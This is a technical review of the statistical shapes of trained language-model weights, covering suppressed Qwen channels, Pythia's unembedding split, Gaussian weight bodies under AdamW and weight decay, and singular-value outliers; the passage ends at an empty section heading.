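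Compression can still reveal something about a distribution's shape if one compares codes designed for different curves. Zhu and colleagues did this for Nemotron-H-8B, a language model from NVIDIA. On its attention weights, a code built for a Gaussian needed 3.50 bits per exponent and one built for a Laplace needed 3.13. If the weights were Gaussian, the Gaussian code would have needed 3.00 bits and the Laplace code 3.13. The attention weights are therefore spread over more scales than Gaussian weights would be, as are the query and key matrices of other models.

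### The suppressed channels in Qwen

Ding found the Qwen population while screening twelve models by the Weibull slope, which he uses to measure the shape of a matrix's body. Three Qwen models had feed-forward matrices with slopes far below the Gaussian reference of 1.205, but only in their early blocks. He then examined eight more Qwen models. The table shows the lowest slope of any feed-forward matrix in the first six blocks and the median slope of the gate matrices from block 10 onward.

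| Qwen models | Lowest slope, blocks 0–5 | Median gate slope, block 10 onward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (four models) | 1.12–1.19 | 1.17–1.19 |
| 3B (one model) | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| 7B (four models) | 0.52–0.62 | 1.19–1.20 |
| 8B (Qwen3) | 0.34 | 1.19 |
| 14B (one model) | 0.40 | 1.19 |

No model falls between 0.62 and 1.12, so any cutoff in that range gives the same grouping. The slope drops in blocks 0 to 2 of Qwen2.5-7B and blocks 1 to 6 of Qwen2.5-14B, in the gate, up and down matrices alike. None of the nine models from other families showed this pattern.

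To find out what had lowered the slopes, Ding examined the raw weights of Qwen2.5-7B in the three feed-forward matrices from each of blocks 0, 1 and 2, plus six control matrices from blocks 14 and 21. In block 1, the log-magnitude histograms had a main hump near 0.01, a smaller hump near 0.001, and a valley between 0.0027 and 0.004. For every hidden neuron, he counted how many of its weights in each matrix lay below the valley.

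The small weights belong mostly to particular neurons. At least 90% of the weights were below the valley in 5,341 rows of the gate matrix, 6,636 rows of the up matrix and 5,402 columns of the down matrix. Of the 18,944 neurons, 5,031 (26.6%) were in all three sets, compared with about 530 expected if the sets were unrelated. Nearly all the incoming and outgoing weights of these neurons are about a tenth of the usual size. If a neuron's gate, up and down weights all shrink tenfold, its output for a typical input shrinks roughly a thousandfold, because the three factors multiply.

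Ding then split each block-1 histogram by whether a weight belonged to one of the 5,031 suppressed channels. Weights in those channels formed a single hump near 0.001, and the remaining weights formed the main body near 0.01. The suppressed channels account for only 52% to 61% of the weights below the valley. The rest come from partly suppressed channels and from the ordinary small weights that any bell curve contains.

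In the control blocks, no channel had more than 3.3% of its weights below the threshold. This comparison is not fully direct, because the controls have no valley and Ding used a threshold of 0.0001 for them. At a threshold of 0.003, an ordinary channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have about a quarter of its weights below the threshold. That is still far from 90%, which a channel with thousands of weights would not reach by chance, so the conclusion holds.

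A second comparison used a participation ratio, which is 1 when all channels hold equal shares of the small weights and approaches 0 when a few channels hold them all. The ratio was 0.92 to 0.94 for the controls and 0.29 to 0.66 for the nine flagged matrices, so small weights are concentrated in particular channels throughout the three flagged blocks. The channel counts given above apply only to block 1.

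It is less clear whether the small weights form a separate mode. The dip test detected a separate mode in four of the nine flagged matrices, with dips of 0.0035 to 0.0101 and p-values of at most 0.00001. The other five had only a shoulder. The six controls had dips of 0.0020 to 0.0022 and p-values between 0.019 and 0.060, none of which remained significant after correction for the 15 tests. The controls' p-values are surprisingly low for matrices with a single hump, which may be due to bfloat16 rounding. Each stored value makes a step in the cumulative curve, and a smooth curve must miss the stepped one by at least half the height of the largest step. For Gaussian weights, this effect alone would produce a dip of 0.0017 to 0.0019. The dips in the four matrices with a separate mode are well above that level.

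Ding also fitted each log-magnitude histogram with a mixture of two Gaussians. The fit assigned 39% to 63% of the weights to the smaller-magnitude component in the flagged matrices, but also 27% to 28% in the controls. When values follow a single Gaussian, their log magnitudes have a skewed distribution, which two Gaussians fit better than one, so a two-component fit can produce a spurious second group.

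The bfloat16 format does not explain the small weights. In each matrix they take between 1,949 and 3,141 distinct values, and no single value accounts for more than 0.29% of them, which is no more than a smooth distribution would produce. Pruning, which sets weights to zero, does not explain them either, because only about three in a million weights are exactly zero in both flagged and control matrices.

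The cause is unknown. The 7B base models already have the group, so later training on mathematical text did not create it, and that training barely changed the lowest slope (from 0.53 to 0.52 in Qwen2, and from 0.57 to 0.62 in Qwen2.5). The boundary between 1.5B and 3B suggests that size matters, but the models also differ in depth, generation and training recipe. If the model stopped using a channel during training, weight decay could shrink it evenly, which would fit the single hump near 0.001. Testing this would require checkpoints from the period when the channels shrank, or new training runs with different amounts of decay.

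### Near-zero weights in query and key matrices

The query and key matrices of the OLMo models also have unusually many very small weights, but these don't form a second peak at a particular magnitude. Ding found that in OLMo-1 the distribution stretches down to about 0.00001 in blocks 8 to 17 and 23 to 27. Any large matrix has a few weights that small, but the query and key matrices have more of them than the same model's value, output and feed-forward matrices, whose distributions stay compact. OLMo-2 has a similar excess, which is why none of Ding's three curves matched its smallest query and key magnitudes.

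Training seems to produce the excess gradually. In Pythia, the small-magnitude tail of the weight distribution in the fused query-key-value matrices lengthens from checkpoint to checkpoint, while the main body stays narrow. Qwen2.5-14B has a similar tail. In Qwen3-8B, which normalizes each query and key vector before comparing them, the tail is shorter and appears in fewer blocks. The normalization could be the reason, but the two models also differ in size and training data.

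No single explanation for the excess of small weights has clear support. Entire heads may have shrunk, and pooling their weights with those of normal heads would then produce the excess, much as suppressed channels do in Qwen. Small weights may instead be scattered through every head. Ding's channel analysis covered only feed-forward matrices, and applying it to the heads and columns of the OLMo matrices would help decide between the two.

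### Normalization gains

Normalization gains usually start at 1, so a histogram that pools them with the entries of the weight matrices can have a small bump far from zero that comes only from the gains.

The location of that bump means little, because gains centred near 0.45 followed by a matrix $W$ give the same result as gains centred near 0.9 followed by $W/2$, provided any bias in the normalization layer doubles too. Differences among gains in the same layer are more informative. A gain near zero almost removes one coordinate of the residual stream from the input to the next block. A row of tiny weights in the following matrix would have the same effect, but a histogram of that matrix would not show the effect of a small gain.

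Gains are also the weights where rounding is most easily mistaken for a preference for certain values. Bfloat16 has only about 39 values between 0.9 and 1.1, spaced twice as far apart above 1 as below it. A histogram of gains that stayed near their starting value of 1 will therefore show clumps, even if training moved the gains smoothly.

### The split in Pythia's unembedding

In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024) tracked the unembedding weights of small Pythia models through 143 checkpoints. In the 70M model, the unembedding matrix (512 × 50,304) has about 26 million weights, compared with 19 million outside the embedding and unembedding. Early in training, the distribution of unembedding weights had a single hump, which widened and then split into two at roughly equal distances above and below zero. The split happened at about step 80,000 in the 70M model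 and step 105,000 in the 160M model. It also happened in the 14M and 31M models.

Nicolini and colleagues interpreted the split as a sign that the weights had reached a stationary state, in which further training would hardly change them, and proposed using it as a signal to stop training. They also saw it as a natural quantization and connected it with networks trained to use only three weight values. The 410M model's weights had not split by the last checkpoint, at step 143,000, but they expected this to happen with longer training.

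Part of the case for a stationary state is a quantity called mean square displacement, which rose until the split and then dropped sharply. Displacement should measure how far each weight has moved from its starting point, but the paper's formula adds up each weight's values over all checkpoints so far and takes the variance of these sums. If the weights had settled at fixed positive and negative values, each sum would keep moving away from zero and the variance would keep growing. With this definition, the drop does not support the claim that the weights stopped moving.

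The other main evidence is perplexity, which they calculated on 500 passages from Lambada, a word-prediction test. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

Nicolini and colleagues report that perplexity "drops to zero" at the checkpoints where the split begins. Under their own definition, perplexity cannot be lower than 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so no term $-\log p$ can be negative. The zeros may come from a numerical fault or an error in the code, or the plots may show some other quantity. They found a similar drop when they had the models complete passages and scored the generated tokens. A model that keeps repeating a phrase assigns high probability to each next token, so low perplexity on its own output would not show that the text was good.

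Other measurements indicate that the small Pythia models got worse late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Why do small language models underperform?* that the loss on text sampled from the training data rose toward the end of training in models of up to 410 million weights. They call this saturation. The table compares the best and final checkpoints of the 160M model on standard tests.

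| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada perplexity (lower is better) | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| Lambada accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Godey and colleagues also measured the singular values of the unembedding matrix. In the small models, these gradually became almost equal, then one abruptly became much larger than the others. This jump roughly coincided with the loss of performance. At about the same time, the final residual vectors of different tokens began to point in similar directions, an effect called anisotropy. In the Pythia family, only models with 160 million weights or fewer had strong anisotropy in the last layer.

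One process could account for both the split in the histogram and the dominant singular value. The unembedding holds one vector $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score is its product with the final residual vector $h$. When the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_v}=\left(p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y]\right)h ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every update pushes its vector away from $h$. If the vectors $h$ point in similar directions, thousands of rare tokens drift the same way. The optimizer may also explain why the two groups are about equally far from zero. Adam, the method used to train most language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Under a steady push, all coordinates then move at about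 the same speed, some up and some down.

The result would be a large component shared by most token vectors, with coordinates near some value $+a$ or $-a$. The pooled entries would then form two humps, and the matrix would have one dominant singular value. The shared component may also explain a third observation. Nicolini and colleagues multiplied random vectors by the unembedding matrix and found that the rank of the outputs' covariance, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably, collapsed at the split. If one direction dominates and the threshold for "appreciably" scales with it, the other directions are no longer counted.

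This account is an inference from the two studies, and neither tested it. Godey and colleagues propose that the dominant direction follows token frequency, citing earlier research that connects anisotropy with unequal word frequencies, but they present this as a hypothesis. A simple check would be to subtract the average token vector from every column of the unembedding. This shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. If the two humps merged, the split would be mostly a shared offset that does not affect the model's predictions.

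The drift account also makes natural quantization unlikely. Nicolini and colleagues did not test whether the model still worked after each weight was rounded to the centre of its group, which would be needed to show that the weights had effectively settled on two values. If the groups come from a shared offset, rounding would give most tokens the same vector and the same score, because it would remove the small deviations that distinguish one token from another.

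The underlying cause of saturation is less certain. Godey and colleagues attribute it to the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the predictions a narrow model can make. With residual vectors of length $d$, the scores for all possible contexts form a matrix of rank at most $d$, while natural language seems to require a much higher rank. When they attached new unembedding matrices of restricted rank to larger, frozen models, performance became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000. The 70M and 160M models have widths below this, at 512 and 768, and the 410M model has a width of 1,024.

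These experiments show that a low rank hurts performance. But a model's width doesn't change during training, so the bottleneck alone does not explain why performance improves for most of training and then declines. OPT-125M, a small model from another developer, lacks strong anisotropy in its last layer, so a narrow model does not always develop the problem.

The two papers lead to different expectations about wider models. The 1B model, with a width of 2,048, should split once it has trained for long enough if Nicolini and colleagues are right, but not if width is the deciding factor. Either way, the split would be a poor signal for ending training, because in the available measurements it occurred at about the time the small models were already losing performance.

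## Why do most weight matrices keep a bell-shaped body?

Weights are initialised from a Gaussian distribution. In Pythia, the body of a typical feed-forward matrix is still nearly Gaussian after 143,000 updates, even though the training objective does not favour any particular histogram. The best-supported explanation is that each trained weight is mostly a sum of many small, partly random updates, and such sums tend toward a Gaussian, while weight decay limits how wide the distribution becomes. This explanation predicts the width of the weight distribution well in one small training run but badly in the released Pythia models. The most direct test is to train from a non-Gaussian start, but there is little evidence from such runs.

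### Did the weights stay near their starting values?

If training only nudged the weights, the final histogram would be a slightly blurred copy of the initial one. Neural tangent kernel theory gives some reason to expect this, because it describes networks so wide that tiny changes to each weight add up to large changes in the output. The final matrix should then have a small displacement relative to the initial norm, and a cosine similarity to the initial matrix close to 1:

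$$\cos(W_0, W_{\mathrm{final}})=\frac{\langle W_0, W_{\mathrm{final}}\rangle}{\lVert W_0\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{final}}\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Ding compared the initial and trained weights of 360 matrices from five sizes of Pythia. Training moved 347 of them by more than their initial norm, and the median displacement was 1.0 to 7.9 times that norm, depending on model size. The matrices also changed direction, since the median cosine between initial and trained weights was only 0.03 to 0.47. The displacement therefore did not come only from every weight growing by the same factor, which would have preserved the shape of the distribution.

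The squared cosine is the share of the final matrix's squared norm that lies along the initial matrix. This share is 22% at the highest median cosine and under 1% for the attention and feed-forward output matrices, whose median cosines are 0.03 to 0.09. Even in the 22% case, if the other 78% came from an independent learned part with a non-Gaussian shape, adding the initial weights would lower that part's excess kurtosis by only about 40%. The learned part must therefore have a nearly Gaussian body of its own.

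The change was also gradual. Across ten checkpoints of the 160M model, cosine similarity to the starting weights fell from each checkpoint to the next in 47 of 48 matrices, while the typical shape of the feed-forward and attention output matrices changed by about 1%. In several Pythia models, Conjecture found that the feed-forward matrices' distance from initialization rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then levelled off or declined. The feed-forward input matrix in the first block moved much less than the others, so closeness to the starting weights may still help explain the bell shape of a few matrices.

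### A sum of many updates

The central limit theorem offers a different explanation. If $u_t$ is the update at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a weight trained without decay ends at

$$w_T = w_0-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t .$$

The sum of $T$ independent updates, each with excess kurtosis $\kappa$, has excess kurtosis $\kappa/T$. After 143,000 updates, the total would be nearly Gaussian even if the individual updates were far from it. Short-term correlations between updates reduce the effective number of independent terms, but that number remains large.

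The theorem describes one weight over many hypothetical training runs, whereas a histogram shows many weights from one run. For the histogram to be Gaussian as well, the weights must have similar variances and must not depend on each other too strongly. Adam helps keep the variances similar because it rescales updates so that weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. If the variances still differ between groups, as they seem to between attention heads, the pooled histogram has heavier tails. The explanation is therefore consistent with the odd shapes of some query and key matrices, but it does not predict which matrices will have them.

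It does predict that the final shape should hardly depend on the initial shape. One could test this by drawing the starting weights uniformly between $-\sqrt3\,\sigma$ and $\sqrt3\,\sigma$, which gives the same variance as a Gaussian but a kurtosis of 1.8. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), replacing Gaussian starting weights with others of equal variance has an effect inversely proportional to the network's width, so a wide model should behave almost the same at first with either start, which makes the comparison fair. If the weights then moved as far as Pythia's did and the updates summed to a Gaussian, what remained of the uniform start would lower the final kurtosis by at most about 0.06 at the median cosines Ding measured.

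Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, compared Gaussian and uniform initial weights in small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They described collections of weight matrices by sums that do not depend on how the neurons are numbered, such as the sum of all squared entries. A model with independent Gaussian entries matched these sums well at initialisation but poorly after training. A 13-parameter Gaussian model that allows correlations between entries fit the trained matrices well for both kinds of initial weights.

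That result suggests that training produces correlations while keeping the weights close to a broader Gaussian family. It doesn't show how individual weights are distributed, because a sum over thousands of uniform entries is already close to Gaussian. Hirst and Ramgoolam use the central limit theorem to explain why their simple model fits the uniform initialization. Their sums could look the same whether or not the histogram of weights had changed from flat to bell-shaped.

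Si and colleagues say that weights become Gaussian regardless of the initialization strategy, but their fine-tuning experiment compares Kaiming and Xavier initialization, two rules for setting the variance of the starting values. The fine-tuning methods they used also build each weight change largely from the product of two thin matrices. Each entry of that product is a sum of several terms, which can make the histogram bell-shaped even without a long series of updates.

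### Weight decay and the width of the bell

A sum of independent updates would keep widening as training continued. Weight decay prevents this. In the simplest model, with $\lambda$ now standing for the strength of the decay,

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)w_t-\eta u_t ,$$

where the updates $u_t$ are independent and have mean zero and variance 1. The variance $V$ stops changing when the loss from decay equals the gain from new updates:

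$$V=(1-\eta\lambda)^2V+\eta^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=\frac{\eta}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}\approx\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}.$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0003 and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, the standard deviation of the weights is about 0.039 once decay balances the updates. The influence of an old update fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 33,000, so each weight is a weighted sum of recent updates. Its excess kurtosis is about $\eta\lambda\kappa$, or 0.00003 times the excess kurtosis $\kappa$ of a single update. The bell shape still comes from the central limit theorem, and accounting for decay also lets us predict its width.

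Real training differs from this model in several ways. The learning rate rises at the start and then falls, so the balance point keeps moving. Many runs are too short to reach it. By Ding's figures, the Pythia runs lasted between 0.17 and 1.43 timescales, even when he treats every step as if it used the peak learning rate. Updates are also not independent, because Adam averages recent gradients (momentum) and the gradients depend on the current weights.

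Momentum matters a great deal when one tries to measure how random the updates are. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, splits the change in a matrix's squared norm into three parts, apart from negligible terms:

$$\Delta\lVert W\rVert_F^2=-2\eta\langle W,u\rangle+\eta^2\lVert u\rVert_F^2-2\eta\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first part, alignment, measures how far the step points along the existing weights, the second comes from the size of the step, and the third is decay. Ding trained models with Pythia's 70M architecture from scratch on Wikipedia text for 20,000 steps and measured the three parts using the optimizer's internal state. Across four random seeds, alignment made up 88% to 94% of the sum of the parts' absolute sizes during the first 5,000 steps. By the last step, alignment and decay nearly cancelled each other.

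Random gradients would produce almost the same split between alignment and squared step that Ding measured, though he calls the alignment part the learning signal. Ding used a momentum of 0.9, so each update shares most of its gradients with the one before. The current weights already contain the earlier updates, so the new step tends to point along them even if the gradients have no consistent direction. For independent gradients, this overlap contributes $2\times0.9/(1-0.9)=18$ times as much growth as the squared step, or 95% of all growth. Alignment also supplied 95% of the growth in Ding's measurements from step 250 to step 10,000.

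The width of the weights in the same run provides a further test of the random model. The calculation in the table starts from the width measured at step 250 and uses Ding's learning-rate schedule and decay of 0.01. It assumes independent gradients and has no fitted parameters.

| Training step | Measured standard deviation | Calculated for random gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
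| 2,500 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| 20,000 | 0.087 | 0.086 |

The match is within 3% from step 5,000 onward. If the updates had all pointed the same way, the weights would have grown many times larger. This suggests that accumulated noise set the width of the body in this run. The model may still have learned something, since a consistent signal can change the predictions a great deal while contributing little to the total variance.

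The same reasoning works poorly for the released models. The next table compares the width at balance, $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$ at the peak learning rate, with widths estimated from the average Weibull scales that Ding reports for the feed-forward and attention output matrices.

| Model | Predicted width at balance | Estimated final width |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.224 | 0.025 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.173 | 0.023 |
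| Pythia-410M | 0.122 | 0.021 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.122 | 0.022 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.077 | 0.017 |

The order is roughly right, and Ding reports a correlation of 0.94 between the final scale and $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. But the weights are 5 to 9 times narrower than predicted, and their width falls by a factor of 1.5 from the smallest model to the largest, while the formula predicts a factor of 2.9. All five models used a decay of 0.01, so they can't be used to test the effect of changing it. Differences between developers are even larger. OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 have the same published learning rate and decay, but their weights differ in scale by a factor of five.

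Too little training cannot explain why the 70M model's weights spread less than random gradients would have made them spread. With the same learning rate and decay as in Ding's run, random gradients would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.15 by step 30,000, but the measured value peaked at around 0.04. The gap may come from batch size, since each Pythia update averages gradients over about 2.1 million tokens, compared with about 12,000 in Ding's run. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise, so a larger share of each update would correct displaced weights rather than scatter them. This is a hypothesis, because the two runs also used different text.

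The displacement measurements suggest that the updates removed some of the random starting values, which independent noise would not do. In the 70M model, weight decay alone would leave at least 24% of each starting value. The attention output matrices grew 1.4-fold in norm, so with independent updates their cosine similarity to their starting values should have been at least 0.17, but the median was at most 0.09.

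The formula for the width is also sensitive to the approximations used to derive it. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives a similar balance for AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) by leaving out momentum and assuming that Adam's rescaling of each weight stays nearly constant. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes momentum in the size of the updates but ignores the correlation between the updates and the weights. With momentum of 0.9 and independent gradients, this omission would make the predicted width 4.4 times too small. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) accounts for the correlation.

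If updates point consistently outward along the weights for reasons other than momentum, the law itself changes. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) gives the norm at balance as

$$\lVert W\rVert_{\mathrm{eq}}=\frac{u\left(c+\sqrt{c^2+2\eta\lambda}\right)}{2\lambda},$$

where $u$ is the norm of an update and $c$ measures its alignment with the weights. When $c$ is small, this reduces to the square-root law. When $c$ is much larger than $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, the norm is about $cu/\lambda$, and the learning rate no longer appears. For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, that threshold is only 0.008, so an alignment of a few percent would be enough.

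*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) goes further and disputes the random-walk account for transformers like Llama 3, on the grounds that the part of each update perpendicular to the weights adds very little to their norm. With momentum, though, each step directly adds little to the norm even when the gradients are random, so this finding may not separate the two cases either.

Changes in weight norms during training are better evidence that weight decay plays a part. Conjecture found that feed-forward norms in Pythia rise, peak and then fall, with a smaller fall in larger models, and suggested weight decay as the cause. The balance model predicts this pattern when the learning rate declines, because the target width shrinks and the weights slowly follow. The larger models trained for fewer timescales, which may explain their smaller fall. In the 6.9B model, the attention output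 weights were still growing at the last checkpoint.

### A sparse optimum plus noise

Si and colleagues explain the bell as estimation error. They imagine ideal weights $W^*$ that an immense dataset would produce, and treat training on $n$ examples as an estimate of them:

$$W \approx W^*+\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}I\right).$$

On this view, $W^*$ is sparse, with a few meaningful values, and the Gaussian body is mostly noise. The formula comes from a standard theorem about estimators, but the theorem assumes a single best solution near which the estimate settles. Neural networks have many equivalent solutions, since renumbering the hidden neurons doesn't change the output. The $I$ in the formula also requires every weight to have the same error variance, which the theorem doesn't imply.

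If this kind of noise produces the bell-shaped body, the body should narrow as training data increases. Qwen3-8B trained on about 120 times as many tokens as Pythia-6.9B, which would make the noise about 11 times smaller if $\sigma$ were the same. Its weight distribution is instead about 50% wider, though the two models differ in too many ways for this to refute the idea.

In their main experiment, Si and colleagues added a fixed matrix of Gaussian noise to each of 72 weight matrices in DeBERTaV3-base, a language model with 184 million weights, and trained only the 72 numbers that scaled the noise. The average score on eight language-understanding tasks was 78.6, compared with 71.7 when they trained only the output head and 88.2 when they fine-tuned the whole model. They concluded that the weight changes in fine-tuning can be derived from Gaussian noise.

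A simpler reading is that training found a useful sign and size for each of 72 random directions. Such a search could work equally well with uniform noise or random signs, but the comparison includes neither. Si and colleagues also found that the sizes of the learned multipliers differed by 0.009 on average between random seeds. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing the multipliers' typical size, and it ignores their signs.

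In a second experiment, Si and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with Gaussian noise and trained only its standard deviation. The average score dropped to 45.1. They took this as a sign that a Gaussian lacks the outliers that good weights need. But the replacement also destroyed the arrangement of the weights, which a histogram does not show. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each matrix would remove the arrangement but keep the outliers. If the shuffled model did no better than the Gaussian one, missing outliers could not be the main reason for the low score.

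Neither experiment distinguishes a sparse optimum plus noise from a sum of random updates. The two explanations are compatible, because accumulated update noise could be the Gaussian part that Si and colleagues describe. They also claim that what remains after removing the noise is sparse.

### Word frequencies and depth

The remaining proposals try to explain why weights become non-Gaussian. Conjecture suggested that they adapt to the skewed word frequencies of text, which roughly follow Zipf's law (the $r$-th most common word appears about $1/r$ as often as the most common one). The evidence is that the feed-forward histograms changed shape during the first few thousand steps, when the loss was also falling fastest, but many other things change in that period. Conjecture also noted that the attention output matrices stay nearly Gaussian despite learning from the same text, which is a problem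 for this explanation.

Word frequencies could still affect particular matrices, such as the unembedding. But they don't explain the shape of the body in general, because most feed-forward bodies stay close to the Gaussian they started with.

In a follow-up post, Conjecture proposed that the final distribution reflects the depth of the network. If block $l$ multiplies the residual stream by a random Gaussian matrix $X_l$ and adds the result back, the whole network multiplies the stream by

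$$(I+X_D)\cdots(I+X_1)=I+\sum_l X_l+\sum_{l>m}X_lX_m+\cdots .$$

Each term corresponds to a path through some of the blocks, and a network with 16 blocks has 65,536 paths. Conjecture simulated this with 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. At depths of 10 to 20, the histograms of singular values resembled those of trained matrices from the 800M Pythia model, which has 16 layers.

The resemblance is in the singular values, and it does not imply that the individual entries have heavy tails. Each entry of a product of two such matrices is a sum of 1,024 terms, so the off-diagonal entries should remain close to Gaussian at these depths. The simulation is therefore compatible with a bell-shaped histogram. But the product describes how an untrained network transforms a signal, and Conjecture does not explain how training would make a single stored matrix resemble that product.

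Conjecture also tested a prediction of this idea, that later blocks should have more Gaussian spectra because fewer blocks follow them. In the 1.3B model this was roughly true of the output matrices, but the spectra of the input matrices either stayed stable or developed heavier tails toward the end of the network. The idea was meant to explain both kinds of matrix, so these results support it poorly.

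### Multiplicative noise

Another theory predicts heavy tails from the randomness of gradient descent itself. In *The heavy-tail phenomenon in SGD* (2021), which Ding cites, Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu showed that certain models of stochastic gradient descent settle into heavy-tailed distributions. The reason is easiest to see for a single weight $w$ that predicts $y$ from an input $x$. With squared error, one step is

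$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta x_t^2)\,w_t+\eta x_t y_t .$$

The random input changes both the amount added to the weight and the factor $A_t$ that multiplies it. By a standard result for such processes, the probability that the weight's magnitude exceeds $z$ falls like $z^{-\alpha}$ for large $z$, where $\alpha$ solves $E[\lvert A_t\rvert^\alpha]=1$. If $A_t$ is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, $\alpha$ is 1 and the variance is infinite. Most weights shrink over time, but a weight multiplied by several large factors in a row becomes very large.

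The near-Gaussian body of feed-forward matrices is evidence against strong multiplicative noise. If their weights followed a Student's t-distribution, Ding's measurements would require a tail exponent above 10. Weaker noise could still shape the extreme tail, which his fits exclude, or contribute to the heavier tails of query and key matrices. Adam may also reduce the effect because it rescales the gradient, so a large weight does not necessarily receive a proportionally large update. The theory also describes weights that have settled into a stable distribution, and much of language model training ends before that happens.

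### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Accumulated updates and weight decay are parts of the same process, and both could operate alongside a sparse learned signal. Multiplicative noise and word frequencies could mainly affect the tails or particular matrices. The most direct experiment is to train the same small language model twice, starting once from Gaussian weights and once from uniform weights of equal variance, then compare individual matrices. If accumulated updates produce the bell shape, the body of a matrix's distribution should be nearly the same in both runs wherever its final weights have low cosine similarity to its initial weights.

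Varying the batch size would help show why random updates predict the width in Ding's run but not in the released 70M model. If the loss is pulling the weights back against noise, larger batches should narrow their distribution by weakening that noise, with the learning rate, decay, text and number of steps held fixed. Changing the learning rate and the decay separately, in runs lasting several timescales, would show whether the final width follows $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ or the $1/\lambda$ scaling that persistent alignment implies.

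One could look for Si and colleagues' sparse optimum by copying a model early in training, continuing each copy on different text from the same source, and averaging the copies' weights. Averaging $K$ copies would divide the variance of their independent noise by $K$. If the part the copies share is sparse, then as $K$ grows, more of the averaged weights should be near zero while a few stay large, apart from any noise the copies inherited before they separated. If the average keeps a broad Gaussian body however large $K$ gets, either the inherited noise is substantial or the learned weights are themselves bell-shaped. Copying the model at several training steps would help distinguish these two cases.

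## What do singular values show that a histogram hides?

Training can shift all sixteen million entries of a matrix slightly, in a coordinated pattern, so that the matrix stretches one direction far more than any other while the histogram stays Gaussian. Singular values reveal such patterns, and many matrices in trained language models have some singular values well outside the range expected of a random matrix. The directions with the largest singular values matter most to a model's performance, but small singular values also matter in feed-forward matrices, and training can store learned information by changing a matrix's directions without changing its singular values. There is much weaker evidence that the overall distribution of singular values measures a model's quality.

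### One learned direction in a random matrix

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the singular values to expect when nothing coordinates the entries. Suppose an $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. When the matrix is large, its singular values $\nu$ have the density

$$p(\nu)=\frac{n/m}{\pi s^2\,\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm=s\left(1\pm\sqrt{m/n}\right), \qquad s=\sigma\sqrt n ,$$

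between $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$, and none lie outside that range apart from small fluctuations at the edges. In a square matrix the lower edge is zero and the upper edge is $2\sigma\sqrt n$.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix of Gaussian entries with standard deviation 0.02, $s = 0.02 \times 64 = 1.28$, so the largest singular value should be about $2s = 2.56$. Suppose training then adds one direction, $\theta uv^\top$, with strength $\theta = 10$, where the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ each have equally many coordinates of $+1/64$ and $-1/64$. Every entry moves up or down by 10/4096, or about 0.0024, which is an eighth of a standard deviation. The variance rises by 1.5%, and the kurtosis changes by less than its sampling error. The old and new histograms look the same, but the largest singular value rises to about 10.2, four times what random entries alone would produce.

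A direction produces an outlier only if it is strong enough. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, proved that adding a few directions to a large random matrix moves its extreme eigenvalues only above a critical strength. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) gives the corresponding result for the singular values of rectangular matrices. In the square case, an added direction of strength $\theta$ produces an outlier at $\theta + s^2/\theta$ if $\theta$ exceeds $s$, and no outlier otherwise. A learned direction of strength 1 would therefore produce no outlier in the example, so a spectrum that stays inside the Marchenko-Pastur range does not prove that training left the matrix random.

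As a control, randomly shuffling the matrix's entries preserves the histogram exactly but destroys the pattern of signs, so the outlier singular value disappears and the largest singular value drops back to about 2.58. Conversely, multiplying the matrix on both sides by random rotations preserves every singular value but makes the histogram nearly Gaussian, unless a few directions dominate the matrix.

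If every entry had moved in the same direction, the mean would have changed, and the resulting outlier would survive the shuffle, which preserves the mean. Shuffling the whole matrix also removes differences in scale between rows or heads. Those differences can widen a spectrum even if the signs and positions are otherwise random. Shuffling within each row would preserve the row scales. In the example, an extreme weight would have to exceed 64 standard deviations to produce an outlier by itself.

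### Gaussian entries with a power-law spectrum

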